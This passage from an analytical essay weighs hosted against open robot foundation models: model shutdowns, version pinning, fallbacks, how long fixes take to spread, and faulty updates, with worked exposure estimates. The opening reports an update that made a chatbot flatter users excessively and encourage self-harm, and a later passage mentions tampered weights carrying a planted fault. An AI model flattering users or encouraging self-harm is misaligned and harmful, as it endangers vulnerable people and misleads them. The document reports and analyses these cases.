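A bad update can do more harm than an outage because the robots keep working. Casper and colleagues give an example from chatbots. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, using the same central control through which it had released the faulty one.

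An attacker who took control of a gateway could send movement commands to every customer's robots or quietly alter the customers' fine-tuned models. Tampering with a published file, by contrast, affects only the makers who download it afterward. Their existing robots keep the old copy, but a planted fault may survive in any new model derived from the tampered file, as the blue-mug experiment showed.

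The provider can also withdraw a model, as Google has done twice with its hosted robot planners. The dates in the table come from Google's release notes (2026) and, for the later notes, from a copy in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The last three rows are general-purpose models, not robot models, but they show how the same service handles replacements.

| Model | Notice in 2026 | Change in 2026 | Days of notice | What happened to requests |
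|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | April 14 | April 30 | 16 | Model shut down |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | July 30 | August 31 | 32 | Model shut down |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | October 8 | October 8 | 0 | Sent to 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2 | December 1 | 29 | Sent to 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 1 | December 15 (planned) | 14 | Will go to Gemini 4 Carbon |

If a provider shuts a model down, a robot whose maker hasn't switched to another model gets no more plans. If the provider instead redirects the model's requests, the robot gets plans from a model that its maker may never have tested. Either change affects every unprepared customer on the same day.

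Redirection can also break the software around a model. The switch from Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the rules for function calling, the mechanism a planner uses to trigger a robot's actions. Google had written on September 18 that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice, which came about six weeks later. For the planned switch from Argon to Carbon, Google warned that responses could take longer and advised customers to check their time limits. If a robot's software stops waiting after five seconds, it can't use a plan that arrives after six.

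### Pinning, testing and a local fallback

A customer can avoid surprise changes by pinning a version, which means requesting one exact model instead of the newest. Google's planners have version names, so customers can pin one, but only until Google shuts it down. Google released ER 1.6 on the day it announced the shutdown of ER 1.5, which left customers 16 days to test the replacement.

The 12 working days before the shutdown left little time to test a robot. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from a flaw that affects one attempt in a thousand, a maker needs about 3,000 attempts. At two minutes each, those attempts would take one robot 100 hours, or 12.5 eight-hour days. A maker with ten robots could finish in a day and a half, but it would still have to fix whatever it found.

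Pinning also delays repairs. A customer that stays on an old version for three months keeps that version's known flaws for that time, just as it would with a downloaded file. The best arrangement is probably to accept urgent fixes quickly and test ordinary upgrades first. This requires the provider to keep the two separate. Before signing up, a customer should ask whether the provider does so, and whether a fine-tuned model stays the same when the provider changes the base model.

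A maker can install a fallback on the robot for outages. The simplest kind lowers the load, releases it somewhere safe and stops, without using any robot foundation model. A more ambitious fallback would finish the task with a small open model such as SmolVLA. But if many customers of one hosted service chose SmolVLA, an outage would switch all their robots to it at once, and they would share any flaws it has. Makers would also have to test the fallback regularly, because it would rarely run in normal use.

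### One flaw, two routes to a fix

Suppose four makers of kitchen robots use the same hosted model, and their robots start knocking over a new kind of clear tumbler. Each maker sees a few broken glasses and may blame a shifted camera. The provider is better placed to notice the pattern because it serves all four. But its servers receive images and return movement commands, which may not show that a glass broke two seconds later, so the provider needs the makers to report failures or upload recordings of them.

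Once the provider understands the problem, it can warn every customer that day, because it knows who they are. Repairing the model usually takes longer. OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update quickly because it had a better version to return to. With the tumbler, every earlier version had the same flaw, so the provider has to collect images of clear glass, retrain the base model and then redo each customer's fine-tuning. It can do all of this itself because it has the customers' uploaded recordings, but somebody should still test the results on each type of robot.

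With an open model, the publisher can do only the first part of this work. If Physical Intelligence retrained π0.5 to recognize the tumbler, it would upload the new weights to openpi. The repository also contains versions that the company fine-tuned for a few common robots. If it repaired the base model but not these versions, anyone who started from one of them would still get the flaw.

Each maker then has to hear about the new weights, repeat its fine-tuning, test the result and install it. Fine-tuning is the easiest of these steps to speed up. It may take less than a day, as it did for two of ashley77's models, which needed 13 and 21 hours. A maker might even skip it if the publisher released the repair as parameter changes to add to existing derivatives, a method that has worked for defenses against patches.

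Even finding the affected makers is difficult, because the closest thing to a record of model ancestry, Hugging Face's model trees, is incomplete. Casper and colleagues write that copies of open models often go through several rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in different countries. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was downloaded more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not recall those copies.

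A fix takes longer to reach a robot through a longer chain of companies. For a robot that runs Ash, the compressed version of π0.5, Physical Intelligence would have to fix π0.5, then Multiverse would have to compress it again, and then the robot's maker would have to deploy it. If each step took a month, the fix would reach the robot after three months.

The limited evidence on how long makers keep old versions is mixed. Eleven months after the improved π0.5 came out, π0 still had more monthly downloads, though students and automated tests could account for most of them. Ultra has used π0, π0.5 and π0.6, and saw considerable improvement at its customers' sites over that time. Makers have an obvious reason to install a model that packs more boxes, but less reason to redo their testing to fix a flaw that their own customers have never complained about.

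The seven-month wait for a fix to LeRobot's network flaw gives a rough idea of how long safety fixes take. That flaw was in ordinary software, which a maker can update without retraining a model.

### What a faster fix is worth

The break-even case isolates the effect of time. With q = 0.1, two robots from different makers have a 0.9% chance of sharing the flaw, whether they use the open base or the hosted model. Multiplying this chance by T, in days, gives the average number of days on which a randomly chosen pair both have the flaw.

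| How the fix spreads | q · s² · r² · T | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, fixed for everyone after 1 day | 0.009 × 1 | 0.009 |
| Open base, all makers update on day 90 | 0.009 × 90 | 0.81 |
| Open base, makers update steadily over 90 days | 0.009 × 30 | 0.27 |

A fix that takes 90 days gives 90 times the exposure of one that takes a day. Retraining alone would make up for this only if it cut the open base's inheritance rate from 0.5 to about 0.05.

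The last row is lower because some makers update before the final day. When half the robots have the new version, only a quarter of the original pairs still share the flaw. Over the 90 days, the exposure adds up to 30 days at the starting level.

The same effect limits the harm from makers that never update. If their robots are 10% of those with the flaw, they make up only 1% of the pairs. Over five years, that adds about 0.16 to the exposure, less than the first 90 days did. Their robots will keep breaking customers' glasses for those five years, but most of these failures won't coincide with failures elsewhere.

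These figures also start on the day someone identifies the flaw, but the robots had it before then. If discovery takes 180 days under both arrangements, the total is 181 days for the hosted model and 270 for an open base whose makers all update on day 90. The open base then has about 1.5 times the exposure, not 90 times, and an inheritance rate of 0.41 would be enough to offset the difference.

The time to discovery can easily matter more than the time to repair. If the hosted provider notices a flaw after 30 days and the makers of open derivatives take 180 days to notice it, the open base has almost nine times the exposure of the hosted model. If an outside laboratory finds the flaw in the open weights after 30 days and the hosted provider takes 180, the hosted model has 1.5 times the exposure of the open base, even with its one-day repair. The choice between the two arrangements may depend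 on whether the provider, who sees many customers, finds flaws sooner than outsiders with access to the weights, but nobody has measured how quickly either group finds them in robot models.

### When the update is the flaw

Suppose the robots were working well until the provider released a faulty update. If the update reaches every hosted robot and fine-tuning doesn't remove the fault, 30% of all robots have it, as do both robots in 9% of pairs. If the provider restores the old version after a day, the exposure is 0.09. The exposure for the downloaded copies is zero because the update doesn't change them.

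This is less than the 0.81 for the slow repair of the open base, but the two numbers are for different kinds of fault. The tumbler flaw has no effect until a tumbler appears, while a faulty update might ruin ordinary grasps all day.

Suppose the condition that triggers the old flaw reaches every kitchen on 1% of days, while the faulty update causes failures every day. Over the 90 days, the old flaw then causes an average of 0.0081 days of joint failure per pair with the open base, compared with 0.00009 days with the hosted model and its one-day fix. A faulty update causes an average of 0.09 days. About a 9% chance of one such update in those 90 days would therefore cancel the hosted model's advantage.

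That threshold depends a lot on how soon the provider notices a fault. If it reverses the update within an hour, the fault does so little harm that the hosted model would keep its advantage even if a fault were certain. If the fault goes unnoticed for two weeks, a 0.6% chance of one is enough to cancel that advantage. People will notice within an hour if a robot stops moving, but they may not notice that soon if it grips slightly too hard.

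A provider can reduce the danger by updating a few customers first. If only 5% of the hosted robots get the new version on the first day, the number of pairs of robots that share a fault in it is 400 times smaller than if all of them get it. But a good repair also reaches the other 95% later.

Downloaded copies have this protection only if the maker controls its own updates. If its software automatically fetches the latest weights or LeRobot version, the maker can receive a faulty update on the same day as everyone else who does this. It would then have the main weakness of a hosted model but no provider to reverse the change.
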